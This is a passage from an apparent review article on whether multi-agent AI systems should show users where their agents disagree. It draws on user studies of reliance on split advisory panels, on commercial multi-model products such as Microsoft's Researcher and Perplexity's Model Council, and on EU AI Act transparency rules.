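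Krishnan used Claude Sonnet to break the original answers into separate ideas and grouped those that meant the same thing. Two judges then rated the ideas without knowing which model had produced them or whether the final answer had kept them. Of the good ideas that only one model had proposed, blending kept 22% and peer review 24%. One lost idea was to recover damaged customer data by asking users to confirm details such as their shipping address the next time they log in.

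Picking one answer and discarding the other two kept 37% of these ideas. A random choice among three equally rich answers would keep about a third, so the blended answers preserved fewer original ideas than a method that doesn't try to combine answers. The blended answers usually read better, according to Krishnan, and were calmer and more complete. A reader would therefore have little reason to suspect that most of the distinctive ideas were gone.

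Peer review favoured ideas that several models shared and kept about a third of the good ones. But the figures for shared ideas are questionable. Picking one of three answers at random should keep an idea that appears in at least two of them at least two thirds of the time, yet the picker kept only 24% of such ideas. Krishnan notes that there were few shared ideas, and the matching may also have missed some that were present. The test used only 16 tasks and no human raters, so it gives only a rough estimate of how much was lost.

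Azhar and Warren, who worked with Krishnan on the question, compare this result to the hidden profile problem in *Why one AI is better than four* (2026). But in a hidden profile task, an agent often fails to mention a decisive fact, while here the final model received answers that contained the ideas. A different instruction to the final model might therefore have preserved them, but better discussion would not have.

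### Sending the draft back for objections

One remedy is to let those who disagree see the draft and object to it. The Habermas Machine, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, did this for groups of people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants in Britain, usually in groups of about five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

The participants first wrote private opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predictions to run a simulated election. Participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote private critiques of the winner. The system used the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way.

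Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They preferred the revised statements to the first versions in 64% to 68% of choices. To check that people didn't simply like whatever came last, Tessler and colleagues compared revisions written with and without the critiques. Groups ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, the machine gave the minority more weight than its numbers warranted. The opposite happened in the summaries of opinions on tariffs and AI, where the people who wrote the opinions had no chance to object.

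Objections may not work as well among agents. ColaCare and MedAgents already send the synthesized answer back to the specialists for review, but Zhu and colleagues found that agents in such discussions mostly repeated their earlier views instead of going back to the evidence. Agents also tend to yield to a majority, whereas people who have written down their own opinion may defend it harder. Besides asking for comments, the Habermas Machine also used the predicted preferences of every group member to choose each statement.

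A statement that everyone can endorse may still hide disagreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews criticism of the Habermas Machine, including Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Critics commonly argue that participants must be able to trace and contest how the system represents them, as well as endorse the result.

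In the drug case, all five agents might endorse the statement "This combination is safe for most people, but ask a pharmacist if you have concerns." The cautious agents could accept it as a fair compromise, and the patient would still not know that two agents had answered "not safe".

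## Experiments on people who see agents disagree

If the app does tell the patient that two of the five agents answered "not safe", the patient might call a pharmacist, ignore the warning, or skip a medicine that would have done no harm. We can calculate which choice would be wise, but we need experiments to learn which one people make. Few such experiments exist, and most date from 2026.

### Measuring reliance

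Someone uses advice well if they follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, and they call following wrong advice overreliance. A person's final accuracy is a poor measure of either.

In a hypothetical experiment, a nurse judges 100 pairs of drugs as "safe" or "not safe", then sees a system's answer for each pair and can change her own. On 80 pairs the two agree from the start, so the advice gives her no reason to change. On the other 20, one of them is wrong, because there are only two options. The system is right on 12 of these and the nurse on 8. She switches on 9 of the 12 and keeps her own answer on 6 of the 8. She therefore follows 75% of the good advice, overrides 75% of the bad advice, and ends up right on 15 of the 20 pairs. A colleague with the same first answers switches on all 12 but keeps his own on only 3 of the 8.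 He also ends up right on 15, but he accepts 5 of the system's errors, compared with her 2.

Some researchers don't ask for a first answer and only compare the final answer with the advice. This is quicker, but they learn less from a match, since the person may have had the same answer in mind before seeing the advice.

When advice is usually right, people also become more accurate just by following it more often. If a system is right 75% of the time and someone follows 60% of its advice, whether it is good or bad, they are right 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 55% of the time. If they follow 80% of it, they are right 65% of the time, though they are no better at spotting errors. An experiment that shows people disagreement therefore has to report separately how often they follow good advice and bad advice.

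### Panels of one, three and five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, recruited 348 people through a crowdsourcing site and ran the study in Japanese. In the main part, 260 of them made 50 predictions each in one of three tasks:

- whether a person described in US census data from around 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year
- whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years
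- whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again

Participants first made their own prediction. They then read the predictions of one, three or five advisers, one after another, each with a short explanation, and predicted again. To make sure participants read the explanations, the researchers had them pick out the facts each adviser had relied on.

Each adviser was a decision tree, a small program that predicts by checking one feature of the profile after another, rather than a language-model agent. GPT-4o turned the tree's three most important features into an explanation. Every tree was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, so the members of a larger panel were individually no more accurate than a single adviser. The trees did not discuss the cases, so their votes are comparable to agents' first-round answers.

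Participants were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice. In the income task, final accuracy averaged 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. In the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. Panel size made no reliable difference in the reoffending task. Five advisers did not significantly beat one in any task, although their advantage came close to significance in the dating task. With only 26 to 32 people in each group, a small benefit could easily have gone undetected.

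The trees learned from the same 500 cases and probably shared many errors, which would reduce the advantage that a majority of five would have over a majority of three if the trees erred independently. People also did not simply go along with the majority, so a more accurate majority would not necessarily have made their own answers more accurate.

How often they did depended on whether the panel agreed. The table covers participants with three advisers, in cases where their own first answer differed from the majority's.

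| Task | Switched to a correct majority: unanimous | Switched to a correct majority: split | Kept own correct answer: unanimous | Kept own correct answer: split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

In the income task, people kept a correct answer only 21% of the time when all three advisers wrongly contradicted them, and 60% of the time when one adviser sided with them. This is the best evidence so far that a visible minority answer protects people from a wrong majority. But the split also made them reject good advice more often. They switched to a correct majority 90% of the time when the advisers were unanimous and 46% of the time when they were split. Counting both cases together, participants who initially disagreed with the majority in this task ended up right 57% of the time against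 a unanimous panel and 51% against a split one.

Some of this caution makes sense, because a split majority is less likely to be right. It is harder to tell how much of the caution the display caused, because the researchers did not choose which cases would produce a split. Splits arose wherever the trees differed, and those cases may also have been harder or looked more doubtful to participants.

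With five advisers, a single dissenter could make participants less likely to adopt the majority's answer. In the reoffending task, participants who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67% of the time when the vote was 5 to 0, 38% when it was 4 to 1, and 21% when it was 3 to 2. The pattern was similar in the dating task. In the income task, 74% switched after a 4-to-1 vote, but only 30% did after a 3-to-2 vote.

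The advice improved accuracy in all three tasks when the vote was 4 to 1 and in none when it was 3 to 2. Confidence also tended to fall after a 3-to-2 vote. In the income task it dropped from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a near-even split confuses people and overloads them with conflicting information. That may be so, but a 3-to-2 vote also provides little information. Even if the advisers were independent, its majority would be right 70% of the time, no more often than a single adviser, while participants alone were right 64% of the time. In a subset of the cases and with about 30 people per group, a gain that small would be hard to detect even if the split confused no one.

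Some of the figures for five advisers are also very rough. In the reoffending task, participants whose correct answer was opposed by four of the five advisers kept it 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of 53 percentage points. Percentages can vary that much only if they come from ten or fewer people, so most of the 27 participants in the group did not contribute to this figure.

Tsuchiya and Baba see both sensible weighing of evidence and social pressure in these results. The evidence for pressure is weak. On average, participants rated the pressure they felt between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6, and those who felt more of it switched significantly more often in only one of the nine groups. Still, some described it, including one who wrote that when the advisers formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along". In a second part of the study, 88 new participants saw three-adviser panels with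 human faces, names and a conversational tone. These features changed neither the participants' accuracy nor their reliance on the advisers, so the advisers' influence probably does not depend on their seeming human.

The main gap for a developer deciding whether to show the split is that no group saw only the majority's answer. People with three advisers got better advice than people with one and also saw where the advisers disagreed, so either could explain why they did better.

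### Agreement that carries no information

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. They also queried GPT-5.1 three times about each car, giving it the asking price and the photographs in one call, the price and the specifications (such as age and mileage) in another, and all of these in the third.

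Every participant saw the verdict from the call that had all the information. Half also saw the separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. Half the participants in each condition also got a written explanation for every verdict they saw. The 2 by 2 design had 60 people in each group. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

Each participant judged 16 cars. The photograph and specification verdicts agreed for eight of them and conflicted for the other eight. The researchers chose the cars so that, according to three car experts, the overall verdict was right for six of the eight in each set. Agreement between the photograph and specification verdicts therefore did not make the overall verdict more likely to be right.

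| Component verdicts | What participants did | Components hidden | Components shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agree | Followed a correct overall verdict | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agree | Overrode a wrong overall verdict | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Conflict | Followed a correct overall verdict | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Conflict | Overrode a wrong overall verdict | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People who could see that the components agreed followed the overall verdict more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing a conflict did not change their behavior. Mishra and colleagues had expected that showing the components would help most when they conflicted.

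Seeing the agreement still raised accuracy on those cars by 3.8 points, because the overall verdict was right three times out of four. If the verdict had been right less than about 58% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy. Over all 16 cars, showing the components raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

Explanations added 2.9 points, again with no sign that they helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Even the group that saw everything scored 66.9%, below the 75% they would have scored by always following the overall verdict. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments with a similar result, in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone.

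By design, conflict was no more informative than agreement, so participants were right to ignore it, although they couldn't know this because nobody told them which of their answers were correct. The lower half of the table therefore doesn't show people failing to heed a warning, nor does it show what they would do if conflict did predict errors.

The conflict may have had no effect for other reasons. The screen did not say what a conflict meant, and each explanation covered only its own verdict. The researchers also did not allow the explanation of the overall verdict to use language that would reveal a conflict, much like a synthesizer that leaves disagreement out of its summary. Participants may not have looked at the component verdicts, since the researchers did not record whether they did.

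### From one system to several agents

Mishra and colleagues describe their set-up as a single system that handles several modalities, or types of input. But each verdict came from a separate run of a model with its own instructions and context, so each run counts as an agent in the looser sense of the word. When the components conflicted, the overall verdict had to match one of them, so participants saw something close to a 2-to-1 vote.

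The finding about agreement probably also applies to voting systems that run one model several times. All three vercits came from the same model and could share the same errors, and so could the runs in such a system. People tend to overlook this dependence. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Yousif, Aboody and Keil in which people treated sources that depended on one another as independent confirmation, even after being told that only independent support should count.

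The finding about conflict is less likely to carry over. The call that produced the overall verdict received all the information the other two had, so participants had good reason to trust it over a component that disagreed. In the drug case, the three agents that answered "safe" have no more information than the two that answered "not safe". Conflicting components may also seem less alarming than conflicting agents. A car can look good in photographs and still have too many miles for its price, but if five agents disagree on the same question about the same two drugs, some of them must be wrong.

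### Watching agents hold out or switch

In a chat, users can watch agents hold or change their positions as well as see the final split. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, had 127 people in Britain and the United States talk with three GPT-4o agents. Each person discussed one question of fact, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and one of values or preference, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. They rated their opinion from −50 to +50, and also their confidence, before each discussion and after each of its four rounds.

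The agents took sides according to the participant's first answer, in one of three ways:

- All three opposed the participant throughout.
- One opposed the participant throughout and the other two agreed with them.
- One opposed the participant at first, another joined it in the third round, and the last did so in the fourth.

On the factual questions, participants' opinions moved furthest when all three agents opposed them. By the end, these participants' opinions differed by about 0.75 standard deviations from those of the group with a lone dissenter, and by about one standard deviation from those of the group in which dissent spread. On questions of value, the arrangement of the agents made almost no difference.

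People who moved a lot did not always give in to the agents. When three agents disputed their factual answer, 24% of participants moved only towards the agents, 17% moved only further away, and the rest went back and forth. At some point, 46% of this group crossed to the other side of the question, compared with 26% of those who faced a lone dissenter and 37% of those who saw the dissent spread. These differences could be due to chance.

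Lee and Lee also found hints that a lone dissenter changes what people really think, as minorities can in research on human groups. On factual questions, 14 of 43 people who faced a lone dissenter moved only towards it, while 10 of 41 who faced three opponents moved only towards them. The difference is small, and participants' own reports of going along with the group, or of truly changing their minds, did not differ between the arrangements.

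Some participants described a dissenter as useful. One wrote that it "forced me to reconsider my reasoning". Specific evidence such as dates and definitions persuaded people, but vague or repeated objections came across as stubborn. Participants also rated the agents in the lone-dissenter group as more trustworthy, competent and useful than those in the group where all three opposed them. But the lone-dissenter ratings average the dissenter with two agents that agreed with the participant. The dissenter scored slightly lower than the other two, so people may just have liked having agents that agreed with them.

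The group in which dissent spread most resembles a discussion that ends in consensus. On factual questions, participants in this group finished about 0.8 standard deviations more confident than those who faced a lone dissenter. In a shorter paper on the same experiment, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when the information has not changed. Other participants grew suspicious when agents switched without an explanation. Showing the patient how the two cautious agents changed their answers to "safe" could therefore make the answer seem more reliable or more contrived, whether or not the agents had good reasons.

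People also judged which agents were independent. Some dismissed the agents that supported them as yes-men and believed the dissenter was thinking for itself, but all the agents ran on the same model and had been instructed which side to take.

The experiment can't show whether dissent improved anyone's decisions, because Lee and Lee analysed how far opinions moved, not whether people ended up right. Half of the factual statements were true and half were false, but the agents opposed the participant's answer either way. The same limit applies to *The More, The Stronger?* (2025), in which people discussed two paintings with either one agent or five, because a preference between paintings can't be right or wrong. Opinions shifted further towards the agents' view when there were five, which fits the idea that a united group is more persuasive.

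### Several replies from one model

A simpler way to reveal disagreement is to show people several replies to the same question. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tried this with 19 people at a university, nearly all graduate students. Each participant considered one question with a single GPT-4 reply, with ten replies, and with ten replies in which similar passages had the same colour. Afterwards they rated their workload, their trust in the model and how human it seemed.

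None of the ratings produced a statistically significant result. With so few people spread over four questions, only a very large effect would have been detectable. The interviews are more informative. Several participants checked the replies against one another and took consistency as a sign of accuracy. One said that ten outputs gave "a little bit more confirmation". Another said that frequent disagreement would lower their trust, but also took the variety of the replies as a sign that the model knew a lot.

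Consistent replies can mislead, as they do on one question about three women. Keira is the oldest child in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and both have brothers. Olive has a sister. Asked which of them has an elder brother, a model should answer Clarissa, since an oldest child has no elder siblings. The paper prints a set of ten replies to this question, and eight begin by naming Keira. Counting the opening answers would mislead a reader, who might notice from the reasoning that several replies contradict themselves. Two of the eight go on to argue that Clarissa has the elder brother.

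The participants had up to four minutes for each plain set of ten replies. People with a question about their medicine may not want to spend that long, and the study does not show whether participants who read all ten were right more often.

### What workers say they want

People may say they want disagreement but still not trust it when they get it. For *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?* (2026), Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 18 employees of a large technology company in July and August 2024. Each employee took a real work problem to a group of GPT-4 agents: a designer, an engineer, a machine-learning researcher, and a "sage" that could summarize the conversation.

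The employees valued colleagues who challenged them and wanted the same from the tool. One wondered if it would ever say "that's a bad idea". Yet they trusted the agents most when a suggestion matched what they already had in mind. When a suggestion was unfamiliar, they wanted sources or an explanation first. A minority answer shown without either might therefore carry little weight, even with people who say they want to be challenged.

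Participants had little chance to show how they would react to a real dispute among the agents, because the researchers had instructed the agents to build on one another's replies in the spirit of "yes, and", which kept disagreement to a minimum. Nearly every participant also spent over half of the conversation with a single agent, so they did not hear from all the agents equally.

The interviews raise a difficulty that the experiments leave out. One data scientist said she can interpret a colleague's opinion because she knows what they have worked on and what they value, but she can't do this for a model. Similarly, a patient can guess why a pharmacist and a surgeon disagree about a drug, but can't tell from the agents' numbers why agents 2 and 4 disagree with agents 1, 3 and 5. Another participant worried that three perspectives might look like a complete set and hide that nobody had spoken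 for some of the people affected.

### Where the results agree and clash

In all of the experiments, people found a united group persuasive, at least on factual questions. Visible agreement made people follow both right and wrong advice in the car study, and unanimous panels had the same effect in the prediction tasks. In the chats, three opposing agents moved people's factual opinions the most. Since agents often agree without checking anything independently, a display that always includes the vote could make false consensus more convincing. For example, a patient whose agents began split 3 to 2 and ended at 5 to 0 might trust "five of five agents" more than the word "safe" on its own.

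The results differ more on questions of values and taste. Five agents shifted opinions about paintings more than one did, but in Lee and Lee's experiment it made little difference on such questions whether all three agents opposed the participant or only one did. The two experiments made different comparisons, and people may also hold firmer views on tipping than on two paintings they have just seen.

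The findings conflict most clearly on how visible disagreement affects people. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people relied much less on a split panel than on a unanimous one, but in the car study, showing a conflict had no effect. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lu, Wang and Yin in which a second opinion that disagreed with the first made people rely less on the AI, whether or not the AI was right.

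Much of the disagreement between the panel study and the car study disappears once the same comparison is made in both. In the car study, participants who saw the component verdicts overrode a wrong overall verdict 25.0% of the time when the components agreed and 46.7% of the time when they conflicted, similar to the 21% and 60% in the income task. Most of the difference in the car study arose because visible agreement made people less careful, rather than because visible conflict made them more careful. Participants who could not see the component verdicts overrode wrong verdicts on the conflicting cars almost as often, 46.2% of the time.

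The same could be true of the panels, where a dissenting adviser may help people mainly by sparing them the extra persuasion of a unanimous wrong answer. If dissent itself makes people careful, showing a patient that their agents split 3 to 2 should help. If only unanimity has an effect, the patient would make the same decision whether they saw the split or only the majority's answer.

### The missing experiment

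To settle this, researchers would need to give all participants the same questions and the same agents' answers, and vary only how much of the dissent they show. One group would see only the majority's answer. Another would also see the split, and a third would see the split and the dissenting agents' reasons. If the agents discuss the question, a further group could see both the first-round and final splits, since discussion may have removed the dissent before the final vote. Participants would answer once before seeing any of the agents' answers, so that researchers could measure separately how often participants follow good advice and how often they override bad advice.

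The car study deliberately made agreement uninformative to isolate its persuasive effect, so it was a poor test of whether people can use agreement. This experiment should use a mix of questions on which splits predict errors about as well as they do in real systems. Some participants should learn the right answers as they go, so that they have a chance to notice the connection.

Participants should also have something useful to do with a warning. In the prediction tasks and the car study, they could only choose between two answers. Suppose that someone is right 64% of the time alone, and that the agents are independent and each right 70% of the time. Even a 3-to-2 majority is then more likely to be right than that person, who should follow the majority whatever the split, unless they have some special reason to be sure of a particular answer. Seeing the split could hardly help them. It is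 more useful when people can check an answer with little effort, as when a patient calls a pharmacist, because it shows them which answers are worth checking. The experiment could offer a reliable second source that takes some time or money to consult, and record whether people turn to it when the majority is wrong.

An experiment on whether showing dissent helps people would have to be large. With 240 people making 16 decisions each, the car study could reliably detect only an overall difference in accuracy of at least 3.7 points. Showing dissent can directly help only on questions where the agents disagree and the majority is wrong. In the 2-to-1 votes that He and colleagues audited, the majority was wrong one time in four. At that rate, a participant who answers 16 questions, half of them with split votes, would see only two wrong majorities.

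## What current products show their users

Without the results of such an experiment, companies have had to decide how much disagreement to show users. Some products now mark where their models disagree, others run several agents and return one answer, and one Microsoft tool does both.

### Two modes in Microsoft's Researcher

Researcher is the part of Microsoft Copilot that searches the web and a user's work files and writes a report with citations. In its Model Council mode, GPT and Claude each research the same question and write a full report. A Microsoft help page says the user gets both reports and a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes. The Microsoft blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) says a separate judge model writes this summary and also checks for differences in magnitude and framing. It should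 therefore detect when both reports warn that combining two drugs causes bleeding but give different rates.

This mode keeps more of the disagreement than most. The two models work separately, so neither can change its answer to match the other's, and with only two, neither can be outvoted. But each model writes only one report, so a user can't tell whether Claude would give the same warning on a second run.

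Agreement between the two reports is also weaker evidence than it looks. If their errors were as correlated as those of the judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, two models would count as about 1.3 independent ones. Microsoft suggests that users can choose between the reports "with higher confidence", but in the car-price experiment, visible agreement made people follow both right and wrong verdicts more often.

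In Researcher's other mode, Critique, GPT drafts a report, and Claude reviews it and writes an improved version. Claude looks for reputable sources, checks whether the report fully answers the request, and requires a citation for every key claim.

Such a review could add a warning that the draft missed, but it could also remove one. Suppose GPT infers from two separate facts that two drugs are dangerous together, but finds no source that discusses the combination. A reviewer that requires citations might delete the warning, and the patient would want to know that it had been deleted.

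Microsoft's help page for Critique does not mention any way to see the draft or the reviewer's changes, and the general guide to Researcher describes only the finished report. The documentation doesn't make clear whether users can see what the review changed. Even a full list of changes would not show what Claude would have concluded alone, because Claude starts from GPT's draft.

Microsoft tested whether the review improves reports. According to gauravanand, GPT-5.2 graded reports on 100 research tasks and scored those written with Critique higher than single-model reports on all four measures, including factual accuracy (by 2.58 points) and breadth and depth (by 3.33). This is a good argument for the review step. However, the grades are for finished reports, and the average could rise even if the reviewer removed correct points from some of them.

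Microsoft's descriptions differ on whether Critique is the default. The March announcement said it would run whenever a user left the model picker on "Auto". Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), a notice to administrators updated in April, says it runs when the user selects it, which matches the help page. Both modes are previews for organizations that have joined Microsoft's early-access programme. In August, Microsoft's roadmap entry *Critique in Researcher* (2026) gave December 2026 as the planned date for Critique's general release.

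### Councils of three models

In February 2026, Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a feature also called Model Council. It sends a question to three models from different companies, and a synthesizer compares their answers and writes one reply. According to AiNews' *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*, an article written with ChatGPT's help, the synthesizer resolves discrepancies where it can and shows in its reply where the models agree and differ.

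Resolving disagreements between models can conflict with reporting them. If two models answer "safe" and one answers "not safe", the synthesizer might decide the warning is mistaken and treat the discrepancy as resolved. It is unclear whether the reply would still mention the warning. Users may be able to check for themselves, since the consultancy Generation Digital's *Perplexity Model Council* describes a side-by-side comparison of the three models.

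At launch, Perplexity offered the feature on the web to Max subscribers. It suggests using the feature for tasks such as investment research and major purchases, where a hidden disagreement could be expensive.

Star Chamber, an open-source code review tool, reports how many models raised each issue. Its developer describes it in *The Star Chamber* (2026), a post on the Mozilla.ai blog. By default, Claude, GPT and Gemini review the same code separately. Each returns a list of issues in a fixed format, with the severity, location, category, description and suggested fix. The tool then matches issues by location and category and sorts them by whether all the models, at least two, or only one raised them.

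In an early test, the developer had the tool review its own code. All three models' reviews included the problem that the tool's debates had no way to detect agreement and stop. Two of the three included the problem that one unresponsive model could hold up the whole review indefinitely. The developer judged both problems real and fixed them. In the developer's experience, issues that every model raises are almost always worth fixing, but the most valuable comment sometimes comes from only one model.

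The tool counts issues in a fixed format, so no model has to describe the split. But the tool could still count two different bugs in the same place and category as agreement, or count one bug as two findings if the models gave different line numbers.

Counting the models that report an issue also differs from counting votes. When one of three models reports a bug, the other two may have checked that code and found it sound, or they may have overlooked it. Their omission therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the report, whereas an agent that answers "safe" in the drug case does contradict a warning.

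Star Chamber also has a debate mode, in which the models see an anonymous summary of everyone's comments after each round. Star Chamber's developer finds that models often change their positions and believes they are responding to new arguments. Hao and colleagues' experiments give reason for caution, because the agents they studied adopted about as many wrong answers as right ones after reading one another's reasoning. Anyone who runs debates with the standalone version passes in the previous round's feedback, so they could save it and compare the rounds.

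### Several agents, one answer

Grok's multi-agent model has a leader agent, and developers can get the other agents' work only in encrypted form. xAI provides this work so that the agents can keep their context when the user asks a follow-up question. Developers can store it and send it back, but they can't read it. They also pay for every token the other agents use.

A developer can ask the leader to list disagreements, since xAI recommends asking for structured output such as tables. But if four of sixteen agents warned against a drug combination and the leader reported only one warning, the developer would have no way to find out.

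OpenAI gives developers more access. In its multi-agent mode, subagents report to a root agent and usually have different tasks. OpenAI also recommends the mode for comparing hypotheses and trying separate approaches to one problem, and in those cases the subagents may well disagree. OpenAI encrypts the messages between agents and does not offer summaries of their reasoning in this mode, but subagents can also produce ordinary text, labelled with the agent's name. One of OpenAI's code samples shows the root agent's text to the user and writes the subagents' text to a log.

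Another sample, which OpenAI provides for the newer GPT-6.2 Sol, instructs three agents to review code and the root agent to reconcile "duplicate or conflicting findings". The program then extracts only the root agent's final answer. A developer who copied this sample unchanged would hide the conflicts from users, but could change the instructions to ask for a list of conflicts, or display the subagents' text.

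According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, pro mode applies "more model work" to a request and then returns a single final answer. The guide says developers don't need to ask for several candidate answers, but it does not specify whether the extra work consists of parallel attempts. If it does, developers pay for those attempts without learning whether their answers matched.

Google discloses more about the method behind Deep Think, its mode for difficult problems. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, describes "advanced parallel reasoning" that explores several hypotheses at once. These hypotheses may not be complete answers from separate agents, so Deep Think may have no disagreement between answers to report. For Gemini's thinking models in general, Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that developers receive an encrypted record of the reasoning and sometimes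 a readable summary. The summary might mention a rejected hypothesis, but it does not give a count of answers.

The table compares what each product makes available. "Unclear" means that the published descriptions above do not settle the point.

| Product | Who answers | Who combines | Individual answers kept? | Splits shown? | First-round answers survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Model Council | GPT and Claude, separately | A judge model adds a summary | Yes, as full reports | Yes, in the summary | Yes |
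| Microsoft Critique | GPT drafts | Claude revises the draft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Perplexity Model Council | Three models | A synthesizer | Probably | Yes, but perhaps not those it resolves | Probably |
| Star Chamber | By default Claude, GPT and Gemini | A program groups the issues | Yes, as separate issues | Yes, by number of models | Yes, unless a debate overwrites them |
| Grok multi-agent | 4 or 16 agents | A leader agent | Only encrypted | Only if the leader mentions them | Only encrypted |
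| OpenAI multi-agent | A root agent and subagents | The root agent | Developers can log subagents' text | Only if the developer or root agent shows them | Partly, in the developer's log |
| OpenAI pro mode | A GPT model | Unclear | Unclear | No, one final answer | Unclear |
| Google Deep Think | A Gemini model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Checking a summary of disagreement

In Microsoft's and Perplexity's councils, a model summarizes the disagreement, and like any other synthesizer, it can leave things out. When Krishnan had a model blend three answers, the blend lost most of the good ideas that only one model had proposed. Microsoft's judge may do better, because its task is to point out unique contributions instead of producing one smooth answer. But it could still misjudge which differences matter, as the synthesizer did in the cancer-staging case that Zhu and colleagues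 found.

The post by gauravanand gives benchmark results for Critique but no comparable test of the Council summary. One way to test the summary would be to take pairs of reports that agree, change one report in each pair so that it contradicts the other on a known point, and count how many of the contradictions the summary mentions. Unaltered pairs would show how often it describes a disagreement that doesn't exist. The test should include small but important changes, such as a different dose, because a summary that includes opposite conclusions might still omit those.

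Users of Microsoft's council can check the summary against the two reports. Many won't, because the summary is meant to save them from reading both. But even one user who checks can find an error and warn others, which users can't do when the original answers are encrypted.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets transparency rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring. A general research assistant is not high-risk just because it runs several agents. An app that checks drug interactions might be, depending on its intended purpose and how EU law classifies it as a medical product.

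Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organizations and professionals that use a system, so the rule could help a hospital pharmacist but not a patient who uses an app at home. The provider must also supply instructions that give the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

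Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. Among other things, they must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. Oversight measures should be in proportion to the risks and suit the context in which people use the system.

Neither article mentions disagreement among agents or specifically requires that deployers be told about it. A provider could argue that the output is the final answer, and that overall accuracy figures, clear instructions and perhaps a reliable confidence score are enough to interpret it.

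If a provider knows that narrow votes are often wrong, however, there is a reasonable argument that its system should show users which answers had them. A narrow vote is then a known circumstance that affects accuracy, and the provider should describe it in the instructions. But a pharmacist who reads there that 3-to-2 answers need checking can't check them unless the system shows which answers those are. The argument is stronger for a system that votes on first-round answers than for one whose agents discuss until they agree.

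If regulators accepted this argument, some developers would find it hard to comply. A company that built a hiring tool on Grok's multi-agent model could not show recruiters how the agents split, because it would receive the agents' answers only in encrypted form. It could ask the leader agent for a count, but could not verify it. It could also run several separate agents itself and record each one's answer.

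The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect on July 27, 2026, gave companies more time to prepare by postponing the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). These duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

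## Ways to show the spread of answers

A developer who wants to show disagreement among agents has to decide how much of it to display. The options range from a vote count to the full history of the discussion, and the ones that include more take longer to read.

In the drug case, suppose that agents 2 and 4 first answered "not safe" because the first drug slows the liver's removal of the second. Agents 1, 3 and 5 answered "safe", but agent 3 added that the dose should be low. After the discussion, all five answered "safe".

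### From a vote count to the full record

A vote count adds one short sentence to the answer:

> Safe. Before discussion, 3 of 5 agents gave this answer.

A program counts the first-round answers and prints the result, such as "3 of 5 agents said the combination is safe." The patient can read this in a second and learns that the agents disagreed, but not how. The other two might have warned of a danger or merely asked about the dose. The patient may also misread "3 of 5" as a 60% chance that the combination is safe.

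A list of distinct answers shows what the others answered:

> Safe: 2 agents
>
> Safe at a low dose: 1 agent
>
> Not safe: 2 agents

To build the list, a program or a model has to group answers that mean the same thing. The list is still quick to read, but the grouping can change the result. Here "safe" and "not safe" are tied, but merging the two kinds of "safe" would put "safe" ahead 3 to 2. The list also leaves out the reasons for each answer, so the patient doesn't know what to ask a pharmacist.

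A minority report supplies the reason:

> Three of the five agents first answered "safe." The other two answered "not safe" because the first drug can slow the liver's removal of the second. They later changed their answer, but no agent argued against this reason. A pharmacist can check whether it matters at your dose.

This takes perhaps twenty seconds to read. *BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026), a design for business decisions, also requires each minority report to include what would change the recommendation. In the drug case, that could be a dose above which the warning applies.

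A model usually has to write the report, and it can weaken "not safe" to "some caution may be wise" or make a poor reason sound convincing. It could also find a warning and leave it out while still following its instructions. For example, the prompt in *MAVEN* (2026) tells a synthesizer to look for contradictions and then either state them or "choose the side with stronger evidence".

Side-by-side answers avoid this problem because the patient reads the agents' own words:

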